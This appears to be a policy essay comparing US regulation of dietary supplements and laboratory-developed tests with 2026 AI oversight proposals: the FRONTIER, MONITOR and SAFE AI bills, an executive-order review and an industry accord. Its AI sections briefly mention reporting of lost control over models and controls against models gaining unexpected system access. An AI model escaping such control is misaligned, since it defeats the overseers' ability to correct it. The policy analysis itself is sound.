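On 8 October 2002 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on ephedra. Benninger (2022), a trade-publishing executive writing in the magazine *Natural Products Insider*, recalls testimony from the father of a 16-year-old who died of a heart attack after allegedly taking an ephedra product called Yellow Jackets. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the hearing, asked the government to suspend sales until it could be sure that ephedra was safe. Under DSHEA, the FDA could not do this without first showing that ephedra was unsafe.

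Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, died during spring training in February 2003. He had been taking Xenadrine RFA-1, an ephedra product, to lose weight, and the autopsy report found that ephedra had contributed to his death. The manufacturer's former president told Congress that the real causes included "morbid obesity", high blood pressure, heart disease and the weather. Representative Greg Walden replied that Bechler had weighed 250 pounds three days earlier, ten pounds over his projected weight, and that the 320 pounds recorded at autopsy reflected resuscitation fluids and kidney failure. The cause of a single death could thus be disputed even when the victim was famous and had a full autopsy.

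Eleven days after Bechler died, the government released an evidence review that it had commissioned from RAND, a research institute, the year before. The review pooled controlled trials and found that ephedra and ephedrine products produced about two pounds more weight loss a month than a placebo. No trial had followed users beyond six months. People who took the products had between 2.2 and 3.6 times the odds of psychiatric symptoms, stomach trouble and heart palpitations. The trials were too small to detect rare, serious harms such as strokes, so the reviewers also examined more than 16,000 injury reports. They found 21 serious cases, including two deaths, in which the person had recently taken ephedra and no other cause was apparent, but they did not claim that these cases proved causation.

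### The ban and the court case

On the day of the RAND release, the FDA proposed a prominent warning label and asked the public whether ephedra presented a "significant or unreasonable risk". Illinois banned ephedra in May 2003, and New York and California passed bans later that year. The retail chain GNC stopped selling ephedra. On 30 December the FDA announced that it would ban ephedra supplements. It published the final rule in February 2004, and the ban took effect in April. This was the first time the agency had used its DSHEA authority to remove a product from the market.

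The FDA based the rule on the word "unreasonable", reasoning that a risk is unreasonable when it outweighs the benefit. Ephedra raised blood pressure and heart rate, which endangers some users, while the modest short-term weight loss it produced did little for anyone's health. Under this interpretation, the agency did not have to prove that ephedra had killed any particular person or find the dose at which it became dangerous. The GAO's objection to the 1997 proposal had concerned that kind of dose limit.

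Nutraceutical, a Utah supplement company, sued, arguing that DSHEA did not allow the FDA to weigh benefits, since that would in effect make sellers show that their products worked. It also argued that the agency had no proof of danger at low doses. In April 2005 a federal judge in Utah agreed on both points and blocked the FDA from acting against the company's products with a daily dose of 10 milligrams or less. An appeals court reversed that decision in August 2006, holding that DSHEA requires the agency to weigh risk against benefit and that the FDA's evidence met the government's burden of proof for ephedra at every dose. The Supreme Court later declined to take the case.

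### What moved the FDA, and the industry's account

It is hard to attribute the ephedra ban to any single cause. Bechler's death brought ephedra to national attention, but the government had commissioned the RAND review months before he died. The review improved the evidence, but that evidence still consisted of short trials and uncertain reports. Metabolife's records suggested that the FDA's files had understated the problem, and the state bans and GNC's withdrawal had reduced what a federal ban would cost the industry.

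The new legal reading probably mattered most in court. DSHEA contained the word "unreasonable" from the start, and the FDA knew in 1997 what ephedrine does to the heart, so it could have tried the argument then. The agency had good reason in the 1990s to fear that a court would reject it, but some of the delay came from the FDA's choice of a proposal that needed a precise dose.

Supplement companies make a broader version of this criticism. Benninger blames the ban on "bad behavior by some companies" and on the FDA's unwillingness to enforce DSHEA. Some ephedra products contained synthetic ephedrine or very high doses, or were marketed as replacements for illegal drugs. In this account, responsible companies had urged regulators to step in, but the ban covered every ephedra supplement, including theirs. Benninger also notes that the FDA took until 2007 to publish the manufacturing rules that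 DSHEA provided for. In testimony that Sachs cites, the head of a trade association told Congress that DSHEA had increased the agency's enforcement powers.

Sachs accepts that the law added powers but answers that it also widened the category of supplements and put the burden of proof on the FDA for everything in it. Before 1994 the agency had often treated supplements as though they needed approval. The industry is right that the FDA could have pursued the worst products, pills with synthetic ephedrine or drug-like claims, without proving that ephedra was dangerous. But the agency did have to prove danger to act against plant ephedra with an ordinary label. The industry's account also leaves out the complaints that Metabolife kept to itself, which were the sort of evidence the FDA needed to meet that burden.

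### DMAA and its successors

Many companies replaced ephedra with DMAA, a stimulant that Eli Lilly had once sold as a nasal decongestant. It appeared in supplements in the mid-2000s, most prominently in Jack3d and OxyElite Pro, both from the Texas company USPlabs. Sellers said that DMAA occurred naturally in geraniums, which would make it a plant constituent and so a dietary ingredient, but no company had sent the FDA a notice.

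In April 2012 the FDA sent warning letters to ten companies, citing the missing notices and arguing that synthetic DMAA was not a dietary ingredient. A year later it had 86 reports of illness or death in people who had taken DMAA products. Most of the companies agreed to stop using DMAA. USPlabs held out until 2013, when the FDA detained its remaining stock under a power Congress had added in 2011, and the company destroyed it. Another seller, Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, fought a seizure in court until August 2019, when a federal appeals court ruled against it.

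The government won the DMAA case without having to prove a significant or unreasonable risk. The court agreed that DMAA was not a constituent of a plant in the sense DSHEA intends, so it did not qualify as a dietary ingredient and was treated as a food additive. A seller may not use an unapproved additive unless experts generally recognize it as safe, and DMAA could not meet that test. The lack of accepted evidence of safety therefore counted against the seller, unlike in the ephedra case, where the FDA had to show danger.

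When FDA wins on definitions, the win covers only one substance. In 2013 FDA scientists reported finding BMPEA, a chemical relative of amphetamine, in 9 of 21 supplements labeled as containing the shrub *Acacia rigidula*. The agency sent warning letters only in April 2015, after outside researchers had published similar findings. USPlabs reformulated OxyElite Pro with a different ingredient, aegeline, and again sent no notice. Health officials in Hawaii linked the new version to an outbreak of severe hepatitis in 2013. The notice requirement is meant to let FDA catch such substitutions before anyone takes the product, but the sellers ignored it in each of these cases.

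### The guidance of October 2026

Sellers disputed what counted as a new ingredient and how much evidence a notice needed. In January 2011 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to publish guidance on these questions. The agency issued a draft that July, replaced it in 2016 after industry objections, and finished a part on procedures in 2024. In October 2026, 32 years after DSHEA, it finalized the part on identity and safety. Some sections of the guidance are still to come.

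The new document is more flexible than the industry had feared. According to Daniells (2026) in *NDI notifications*, it takes a case-by-case approach to safety, recognizes alternative testing methods, and makes separate recommendations for plants and probiotics. A company that relies on a history of safe use should document it, with 25 years as the suggested benchmark. Industry representatives welcomed the flexibility but doubted that some recommendations were practical.

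The guidance is not binding and does not change the law's structure, so a company can still sell over an objection. Ephedra also shows a limit of the 25-year benchmark. People had used the plant for thousands of years, but generally not in concentrated capsules, with caffeine, to lose weight. A history of use is good evidence only if past users took the ingredient in a similar way, and a reviewer has to check that separately.

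### Who proves what under the three AI bills

No federal statute requires a company to prove anything to the government before it releases a powerful AI model, although in practice the Trump administration already runs something close to an approval process. The three bills before Congress would create legal duties, but some would require much more than others.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, at or before release. Those above certain revenue and spending levels would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The largest would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safeguards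 continuously. No developer would need permission to release a model.

To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find in writing that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

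Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which followed in December, would require approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, independent organizations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as public release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use.

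| | FRONTIER Act (July version) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty before release | Publish a report on capabilities and risks | Obtain approval | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators |
| Who does the testing | The developer, with licensed outside assessors for the largest companies | Independent organizations | Government evaluators |
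| How the government stops a model | Temporary order after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Withholds approval | Blocks release, or issues an emergency order |
| Closest health counterpart | Supplements | Drugs | Between the two, nearer to drugs |

FRONTIER resembles DSHEA most in its burden of proof, but it would give the government much better information. In the 1990s, the FDA did not have the customer complaints Metabolife had received. Under the July text, developers would have to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of a model or loss of control over it, even if nobody was hurt. An outside assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The summary also defines acceptable safeguards as those that ensure a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For supplements, only a 2006 court ruling established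 that the FDA could make that comparison. Under FRONTIER, the comparison would guide assessors, but it would not be enough to justify an emergency order.

The obstacle would be the threshold, which defines a catastrophic risk as a contribution to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Ephedra harmed people one at a time in different states over a decade, so a rule with this threshold would never have reached it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, similarly argues that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. The sponsors may well want other laws to handle smaller harms, and the July summary preserves generally applicable law. Still, under this section, a model that caused many modest injuries would stay on the market however good the evidence against it.

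MONITOR avoids the problem by making the developer wait for review, but as with new drugs, this would keep a safe model off the market until the reviewers had finished. SAFE depends heavily on the quality of its standards. If a standard is precise, a developer either meets it or does not, and the government does not have to prove danger. If the Secretary blocks a model because it seems too dangerous, a court may have to decide how much evidence the Secretary needs. The answer will depend on the bill's final wording, and the sponsors were still asking for comments on it in November.

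The starting dates also differ. FRONTIER's July version gives the new regulator 180 days to write each set of rules, covering safety frameworks, outside assessors and substantial changes to models. Its emergency power does not appear to depend on those rules, so it could start earlier. Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE's emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. They consider that delay SAFE's biggest problem. MONITOR's approval requirement could hardly work until the new regulator had chosen organizations to do the testing.

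The FDA's experience suggests treating such deadlines with some caution. Congress gave the agency 180 days for its guidance on new ingredients, but the final text on safety took more than fifteen years. An AI regulator might move faster, particularly if the law spells out the duties instead of leaving them to later rules. Until the rules existed, under FRONTIER and SAFE the government would have mainly the emergency power, and would have to justify each use of it.

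## Laboratory tests: a policy of not enforcing and the failed attempt to end it

Congress decided in 1994 who has to prove what about a supplement, but it never did the same for laboratory-developed tests. The FDA began applying the device law in 1976 but did not enforce it against most laboratories, and only later described this as a policy. When the agency tried to end the policy in 2024, a federal court held that it had never had the power it thought it was choosing not to use.

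### Why the FDA left laboratories alone

The fullest official explanation of the exemption is in the FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the rule the agency issued to try to end it. The small, manual tests of 1976 mostly served local patients, and many were for rare diseases or closely resembled standard tests. Laboratories made them from ingredients that suppliers could lawfully sell for clinical use, and the doctor who received the result often worked at the same institution as the pathologist who interpreted it.

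These conditions gave patients some of the protection that regulation would have provided. A faulty test could harm only a few patients, and a doctor who doubted a result could walk down the corridor and ask about it. The FDA already had authority over the ingredients. Reviewing every hospital's tests would have taken a lot of staff time for a fairly small gain in safety.

But the FDA did not limit the exemption to those conditions. By the agency's own account, the exemption "developed as a matter of practice", so in the early years laboratories had no FDA document they could use to determine when a test no longer qualified. For most tests, the agency did not enforce requirements for registration, product listing, manufacturing standards, injury reports or premarket review. It excluded some tests from the exemption, including those that screen donated blood, those for use in a declared emergency,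 and those that consumers order without a doctor.

### What CLIA checks and what it leaves out

Federal law still governed the laboratories themselves, under a 1967 act that Congress greatly expanded with CLIA in 1988. A laboratory that develops its own tests must meet CLIA's standards for high-complexity testing, and its director must be a licensed physician or hold a doctorate in a relevant science. Several times a year, the laboratory must analyze samples whose contents an outside organization already knows.

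The laboratory must also establish for itself that a new test is accurate and consistent before reporting results to patients, but nobody has to approve that work in advance. Inspectors visit about every two years and look at a selection of tests, so patients may rely on a test for many months before an inspector sees the evidence for it.

All of this concerns analytical validity. Suppose a laboratory screens 10,000 people with a blood test for a protein linked to an early cancer, and 50 of them have the cancer. The protein is high in 40 of those 50, but inflammation can also raise it, and it is high in 995 of the 9,950 people without the cancer. The laboratory measures the protein correctly every time, as CLIA requires. It then tells 1,035 people that they may have cancer, but only 40 of them, about 4 percent, do. Discovering this takes a study that compares the results with patients' diagnoses,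 which CLIA does not require. The FDA would normally expect such evidence before a manufacturer sold a kit for the same purpose.

CLIA also oversees laboratories one at a time, so a flaw shared by many tests is hard to notice. The FDA collects reports from all device manufacturers, and by comparing them it discovered that high doses of biotin, a vitamin sold as a supplement, were distorting the results of some common blood tests. The FDA could find the affected kits through its product listing, and manufacturers redesigned them. Laboratories do not list their own tests, so the agency could not tell which of these had the same problem, and in 2024 it said that some might still have it.

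New York State does check tests before use. Its health department told the FDA that more than half of laboratories' applications could not be approved as first submitted, because of problems such as flawed designs and inadequate validation data. Reviewers therefore often found something that a qualified laboratory director had missed or let pass. Some of those laboratories may have fixed the problem quickly, so the figure does not mean that half of all such tests are bad.

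### How a local exemption became a national one

The FDA defines a laboratory-developed test as one designed, made and used in a single laboratory, but the definition does not limit how many patients the laboratory serves or where they live. In 1976 this hardly mattered, because a hospital laboratory mostly served its own hospital. Once couriers could deliver blood samples overnight, a company could build one large laboratory, invite doctors across the country to send samples to it, and still meet the definition.

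A competitor that sold the same test to hospitals as a kit would usually have needed FDA clearance, so a new company could start earning money sooner by running the test in its own laboratory. Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder later went to prison for fraud, did this for most of its tests.

The tests also changed, and by 2024, according to the FDA, many relied on complex software and on instruments that suppliers had not marketed for clinical use. Laboratories used them to screen large populations for common diseases, predict a person's risk and choose cancer treatments. The doctor who ordered such a test might never have spoken to anyone at the laboratory. National companies qualified for the exemption because each test still stayed inside one laboratory, although the FDA had never decided that these companies deserved it and most of the original reasons for trusting such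 tests no longer applied.

### Drafts and retreats, 1992 to 2021

In a 1992 draft guide, the FDA claimed authority over what were then called "home-brew" tests, but it backed off when laboratories objected. In 1997 it partly got around the dispute by regulating the sale of analyte-specific reagents, the antibodies and pieces of DNA that a test uses to recognize its target. That gave the FDA some control over the ingredients, but the agency still did not review how a laboratory combined them or what the laboratory told doctors about the result.

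The FDA's next attempt, a draft policy published in 2006 and revised in 2007, covered a narrower group of tests, those that combine several measurements in a formula to produce a single score, such as the risk that a breast cancer will return. The FDA Group, a private consulting firm, describes these as tests whose results the doctor cannot derive independently. The doctor's inability to do so removed one of the safeguards of 1976, since a doctor who cannot see how a score was produced has little basis for doubting it. Congress later applied similar reasoning in its four-part test for clinical software.

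The FDA cleared one such test in 2007, MammaPrint, which scores the activity of 70 genes in a breast tumor. The agency never finalized the draft, and in June 2010 it announced that it intended to regulate all laboratory-developed tests instead.

The FDA published its plan to end the policy in 2014. Laboratories would first have told the agency which tests they offered. Premarket review would have begun with the riskiest tests a year after the plan became final and reached the moderate-risk ones over nine years. The FDA issued the plan as guidance, a nonbinding statement of how an agency intends to act, and laboratories argued that so large a change needed a formal rule. The FDA shelved the plan after a House committee told it to stop and the 2016 election changed the administration. In January 2017 it published a discussion paper with a milder version that would have left most existing tests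 alone.

In August 2020, amid disputes over Covid-19 testing, the FDA's parent department announced that the agency could not require review of these tests without a formal rule. The Biden administration withdrew that announcement in November 2021. Congress was then considering the VALID Act, which would have created a separate review system for diagnostic tests. The bill did not pass, and the FDA turned to rulemaking under the 1976 law.

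Because the FDA had never carried out a general plan, no court had decided whether it had the authority to do so. Meanwhile the number of tests in use kept growing, and the agency became less willing to disturb them. The 2014 plan would eventually have brought many existing tests under review, while the 2017 paper and the 2024 rule largely spared them.

### The 2024 rule

The FDA proposed its rule in October 2023, received more than 6,500 comments and published the final version on 6 May 2024. The regulation already defined diagnostic products as devices, and the rule added ten words, "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The preamble set out a plan to end enforcement discretion over four years.

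| Date | What the FDA planned to start enforcing |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reports of injuries, malfunctions and corrections; complaint files |
| May 2026 | Registration, product listing, labeling and rules for clinical studies |
| May 2027 | The remaining rules on design and manufacturing quality |
| November 2027 | Premarket review of high-risk tests |
| May 2028 | Premarket review of moderate-risk tests, and of the few low-risk tests that need it |

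By the second year, the agency would have had its first full list of tests on the market, well before it reviewed any of them. The exceptions were also large.

| Tests | What the FDA did not intend to enforce |
|---|---|
| Tests already on the market, if the laboratory made only limited changes | Premarket review and most quality rules |
| Tests that a health system's own laboratory makes for its patients' unmet needs | Premarket review and most quality rules |
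| Tests that New York State had approved | Premarket review |
| Manual tests like those of 1976, certain tests for matching transplants, forensic tests, and tests within the military and veterans' health systems | Any of the device requirements |

The exception for manual tests followed from the original reasons for the exemption, but the FDA excepted existing tests because it accepted that full review of everything on the market could deprive patients of good tests they already relied on. By not enforcing the law for so long, the agency had created a reason to keep not enforcing it for most of the tests in use. Papagiannopoulos reports the FDA's estimate that laboratories would introduce about 10,000 new tests a year, so review would have covered more of the market as old tests dropped out.

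The FDA estimated the rule's annual benefits at $3.51 billion (range $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion) and its annual costs at $1.29 billion (range $566 million to $3.56 billion). On pessimistic assumptions, its costs would have exceeded its benefits. Most of the estimated benefit came from avoiding the harm that faulty tests do to patients. The agency had to estimate that harm from limited evidence because it had no list of the tests or regular reports of their failures.

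The exceptions also gave laboratories little legal security. The FDA stated that an exception did not make a test lawful and that the agency could act against a test at any time.

### The judgment of March 2025

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, whose members include the large testing companies Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued three weeks after the rule came out. The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, filed a second suit, and a federal court in Texas heard the two together.

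The legal definition of a device lists instruments, machines, implants and "similar or related" articles. Judge Sean Jordan reasoned that these are all physical objects, so a device must be one too, whereas a laboratory test is a service that professionals perform. A radiologist who reads an X-ray uses a device, but the reading is not one. A surgeon does not manufacture a device by using several instruments in an operation. If combining tools created a new device, the FDA could regulate nearly every medical procedure.

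The government replied that it was regulating objects, not professional work. A test's reagents and instruments work together to produce a result, and the government argued that "apparatus" and "contrivance" in the definition cover such a combination no matter who assembles it. The judge accepted that the FDA can regulate a test kit that a laboratory makes and distributes. Under his ruling, the same chemistry can need review if the laboratory ships it as a kit but not if the patient's blood is sent to the laboratory. This is an odd result for patients, to whom the difference doesn't matter, but Congress may draw such a line and a court has to follow it.

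Jordan also relied on CLIA. Congress had passed laws on laboratories in 1967 and 1988, before and after the 1976 device law, without mentioning a role for the FDA. A 1988 House report described two federal programs for laboratories, neither of them the FDA's. If the agency already had power over the tests, he wrote, CLIA would be "largely, if not entirely, pointless". The government answered that performing a test and designing one are separate matters.

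The government had the better argument on this point, because even with FDA review, someone would still have to check staff qualifications, daily quality control and the accuracy of individual laboratories. The law firm Ropes & Gray criticized the judge for not addressing the difference between analytical and clinical validity, which both the FDA and CMS had treated as a main reason for the rule. It is harder for the government to explain why the 1988 report did not mention FDA authority over the tests. The government said it had claimed that authority since 1977, but the judge found no such claim before 1992.

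He also cited bills that Congress had failed to pass. These are weak evidence of what Congress thought the existing law meant, because bills with opposite aims failed. Ropes & Gray's summary includes a 2007 bill that would have declared the tests to be devices and a 2011 bill that would have excluded most of them.

Since 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* on 28 June 2024, less than two months after the rule came out, and told judges to find the best reading themselves. The FDA therefore had to defend the rule without *Chevron*. Papagiannopoulos thinks the older doctrine might have saved the rule. It would not have done so before this judge, who found the text clear, because even under *Chevron* an agency could not override clear text. Another judge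 might have found the definition ambiguous and deferred to the FDA.

Jordan called his argument based on the agency's long restraint "extra icing on a cake already frosted". He set the rule aside nationwide, not only for the plaintiffs.

### What the FDA had left afterwards

The Trump administration had defended the rule in court after taking office, which surprised many observers, but it did not appeal the judgment. On 19 September 2025 the FDA deleted the ten words. *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (FDA, 2025) calculates the effect of losing the rule from the agency's earlier estimates, adjusted for inflation. By its central estimates, the country would give up about $3.7 billion a year in benefits and save about $1.4 billion in costs. The agency added that the ranges for benefits and costs overlapped and that it had not counted any effect on innovation.

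Laboratories and many health care organizations welcomed the outcome. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports that the association, which focuses on blood and related therapies, had joined a coalition against the rule because it could burden laboratories, stifle innovation and compromise patient care. Gonzalez (2025), in *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, went further, writing that the rule had threatened to close laboratories and deprive patients of advanced tests. Gonzalez's law firm represented some of the plaintiffs, and the warning is hard to reconcile with the rule's exceptions for existing tests.

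The FDA may have less power after the case than it had before it wrote the rule. Until 2024 it insisted on reviewing tests during declared emergencies, as it did with Covid-19 tests, and laboratories mostly complied. The law firm Ropes & Gray concluded that if the tests are not devices, the agency appears to have no authority over them even in an emergency. The firm also saw doubt about the FDA's authority over some tests that the agency has long approved for choosing a patient's drug, because a laboratory may offer those as a service too. However, a single trial court's judgment does not bind other courts.

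States can still act, as New York does, though Ropes & Gray expects that most lack the money and expertise. Congress could pass a new law. Without one, the remaining federal route is CLIA, on which CMS opened a consultation in 2026. CLIA refers to "valid and reliable" testing, and CMS could in theory try to read "valid" as including clinical validity. But CMS has long held that CLIA does not cover clinical validity, and it supported the FDA's rule partly for that reason. If CMS changed its reading, laboratories could sue as they did in Texas, and under *Loper Bright* a judge would not have to defer to the agency.

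### The federal AI review and the accord

The FDA could at least argue that a statute covered lab tests, but no statute requires developers to take part in the federal review of frontier AI models under Executive Order 14409. The Center for American Progress traces the order to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. A leaked draft of the order allowed 90 days to review a model, while the signed version allows up to 30.

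The order covers the models that the government judges most capable, using a government benchmark. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that this benchmark is specifically about cybersecurity. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations considered the definition of a covered model the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. The administration's final framework, finished in August, described covered models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means August 2026, the definition will cover more and more ordinary models as the technology improves. If the standard instead rises as the most advanced models improve, a model as dangerous as Mythos could drop out of the review within a year or two.

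Outsiders cannot settle this while the framework is unpublished. Conner listed other open questions, including who has access to the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

In September the White House added an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it. According to Stan, it contained four commitments and no deadlines. The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

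The last step is worded more loosely. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to keep models from gaining access to computer systems "in unexpected ways". The published dates include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

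### Who could end the AI arrangements

A company can leave either arrangement. A laboratory could not opt out of the FDA's rule, but it could sue, and the suit succeeded. Although the arrangements are voluntary, the AI companies have reason to stay because the government can pressure them in other ways. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the June measure against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a "chaotic" ban on its use by foreigners and a possible preview of how the administration will regulate. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord and did not might also face the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat false statements to customers as deceptive.

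A new administration could end both arrangements without asking Congress. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office. Federal policy on laboratory tests also changed with each recent change of president, even with a statute and a regulation to slow things down. A new administration could also make the rules stricter. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the voluntary approach but warned that the review could become a gatekeeping system in practice and give future administrations too much leverage over developers. The International Center generally favors light regulation, but its concern here overlaps with that of the administration's critics on the left.

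Courts are a less immediate threat to the AI review than they were to the FDA's rule. The FDA published a binding regulation with its legal reasoning, and laboratories could challenge both. The AI order expressly claims no power to license, and the framework is secret and binds nobody, so a judge would have little to set aside. Companies also could not easily challenge the export controls as the laboratories challenged the FDA's rule, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute under which the laboratories sued. A company could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the government had acted entirely outside its powers, but those cases are harder to win.

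A later president who tried to make the review mandatory under existing law would risk losing in court. The FDA had a broad definition of "device" and had claimed authority over laboratory tests for more than thirty years, and it still lost. Officials who wanted to license AI models would have no statute that mentions such models, and a judge would read whatever older law they relied on without deferring to their interpretation. They could not rely on a record of voluntary cooperation either, since companies can cooperate without conceding that the government can compel them. Anyone who sees the present review as a first step toward binding rules should therefore want Congress to grant the power before officials need it, even if they then use it sparingly.

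The laboratory industry grew for five decades between the FDA's first decision and the judgment, whereas the AI review is only six months old. Companies have not yet built their business around its terms, so Congress or a president could still change them with fairly little disruption. But like the early laboratory exemption, the accord depends on conditions that nobody has stated publicly. The FDA relied on laboratories being small and local but did not require it, and the industry outgrew that condition. The White House has likewise not said publicly how independent an external auditor must be or how much of a company's work the auditor must see. A company that hired a firm on 30 December to examine one narrow control could reasonably claim to have met the deadline.

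## What harms were found, and how much went unseen

Besides making legal arguments, defenders of both exemptions claim that the products rarely hurt anyone. The FDA has trouble checking this because it usually learns of an injury only when somebody reports it, and it has no full list of either kind of product. Researchers have used hospital records to estimate injuries from supplements. Nobody has a comparable estimate for laboratory tests, so the debate over their harms has relied on individual cases.

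### Emergency visits

The best national figure for supplements comes from *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements* (Geller, Shehab and colleagues, 2015), which used a nationally representative sample of 63 hospital emergency departments. Staff read the record of every emergency visit to these hospitals from 2004 through 2013 and found 3,667 in which the treating doctor blamed a supplement. Nationwide, that is equivalent to about 23,000 emergency visits (95 percent confidence interval 18,611 to 27,398) and about 2,150 hospital admissions a year.

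Some of these injuries have little to do with DSHEA. About a fifth of the visits involved children who had swallowed pills unsupervised. Among patients aged 65 or over, more than a third had trouble swallowing, usually a vitamin or mineral tablet. The visits most like the ephedra cases were for palpitations, chest pain or a racing heart. Weight-loss and energy products accounted for 72 percent of these visits, and most of the patients were between 20 and 34. Sellers of these products don't have to warn of such effects on the label.

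Geller and colleagues thought their total was probably too low, because patients often do not mention supplements and doctors often do not ask. They also left out energy drinks and anyone who died before or during the visit. The total could also be too high, because a doctor who sees a racing heart and a bottle of diet pills may wrongly blame the pills.

Long (2015), in *Researchers Estimate Number of ER Visits Related to Dietary Supplements*, collected the industry's replies. An official of the Council for Responsible Nutrition said the results reinforced that supplements are safe, because over 150 million Americans take them and far less than a tenth of one percent go to an emergency room because of them each year. The arithmetic is right, at about one user in 6,500.

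But that average combines people who take a daily vitamin with people who take stimulants to lose weight, and the second group probably runs a much higher risk. Geller and colleagues could not calculate separate rates because hardly anyone collects data on who takes which product. Brand names do not help much either, since the researchers found two products sold as Hydroxycut that had no active ingredient in common.

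### How many supplements there are

DSHEA did not require companies to list their products, so estimates of the number of supplements on sale vary widely. Geller and colleagues cite 4,000 in 1994 and more than 55,000 in 2012, while the Natural Products Association used a figure of 29,000 in 2012. The American College of Physicians' *ACP says underregulated dietary supplements endanger public health* (2026) gives "as many as 100,000". *Dietary Supplement Intake, Adverse Effects, and Reasons for Use* (Hatch-McChesney, Knapik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a database of labels held more than 214,000 by early 2026, but the database includes products that have left the market.

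Some of the disagreement may come from whether each flavor and bottle size counts as a separate product. A listing rule would settle that, and the FDA would know which company to call when an ingredient turns out to be dangerous. Bills to create such a rule have not passed.

### Undeclared drugs and liver injuries

Some supplements contain prescription drugs that the label does not mention. In *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* (2018), Tucker, Fischer and colleagues at California's health department reviewed the FDA's public list of tainted products for 2007 to 2016. Of the 776 products they counted, 98 percent contained undeclared drugs. Nearly half were for sexual enhancement, and these often contained the active ingredient of Viagra or a closely related compound. Another 41 percent were for weight loss, and most of those contained sibutramine, a diet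 drug that left the American market in 2010 because of its heart risks.

Selling these products was already illegal, so they are not examples of what DSHEA allows, but they do show how little the FDA could see. Tucker and colleagues found that the FDA's list named no company for 69 percent of the products added from 2012 to 2016. The agency caught 28 products more than once, and 19 of those contained a different drug the next time. The list can't be used to work out how common such products are, because the FDA tests only part of the market and looks where it expects to find problems.

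Evidence on liver damage comes from registries, in which specialists investigate each case and rule out other causes. Swanson and Fontana (2026) review the American registries in *The contemporary epidemiology, causes, and management of drug-induced liver injury*. In a national hospital network, herbal and dietary supplements accounted for 7 percent of liver injuries from drugs and supplements in 2004 and 20 percent in 2012. In a separate registry of acute liver failure, their share rose from 9.7 percent in 1998–2007 to 22 percent in 2008–2018.

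Supplements' share of cases can rise because other causes decline, and Swanson and Fontana report that antibiotics and some other drugs now cause a smaller proportion of cases. The registry also includes only patients who reached a participating specialist, so these figures do not give a national total. The causes include turmeric and green tea extract, which few shoppers would consider dangerous. People with one particular immune-system gene seem to be especially vulnerable to both.

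The registry network and the FDA recently began a joint project to spot such ingredients sooner by chemically analyzing the products that patients took. In October 2026, Hatch-McChesney and colleagues still judged that the United States has no adequate system for detecting dangerous supplements. They proposed building one from the medical records of the armed forces, whose members use more supplements than civilians.

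### Reports received and injuries estimated

Since December 2007, supplement companies have had to tell the FDA about serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, within 15 days of hearing of them. Doctors and consumers may report any event. *Dietary Supplement Adverse Event Report Data* (2018) counts 15,430 reports of all kinds from 2004 through 2013, the same ten years that Geller and colleagues studied, which makes a rough comparison possible:

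- Reports received: 15,430 over ten years, or 1,543 a year.
- Estimated emergency visits: 23,005 a year.
- Ratio: 1,543 ÷ 23,005 = 0.067, or about 7 reports for every 100 visits.

With the ends of Geller's confidence interval in place of the central estimate, the ratio lies between 5.6 and 8.3 per 100.

If the estimate of visits is about right, the FDA heard about at most roughly 7 percent of them, because it cannot have heard about more visits than it received reports. The exact share is unknown because nobody has matched the reports to the patients, and some reports concern people who never went to an emergency department. The 2018 study put the reporting rate lower, at about 2 percent of adverse events. If that rate applies to all the reports, it implies roughly 77,000 events a year, many of which would not have led to an emergency visit.

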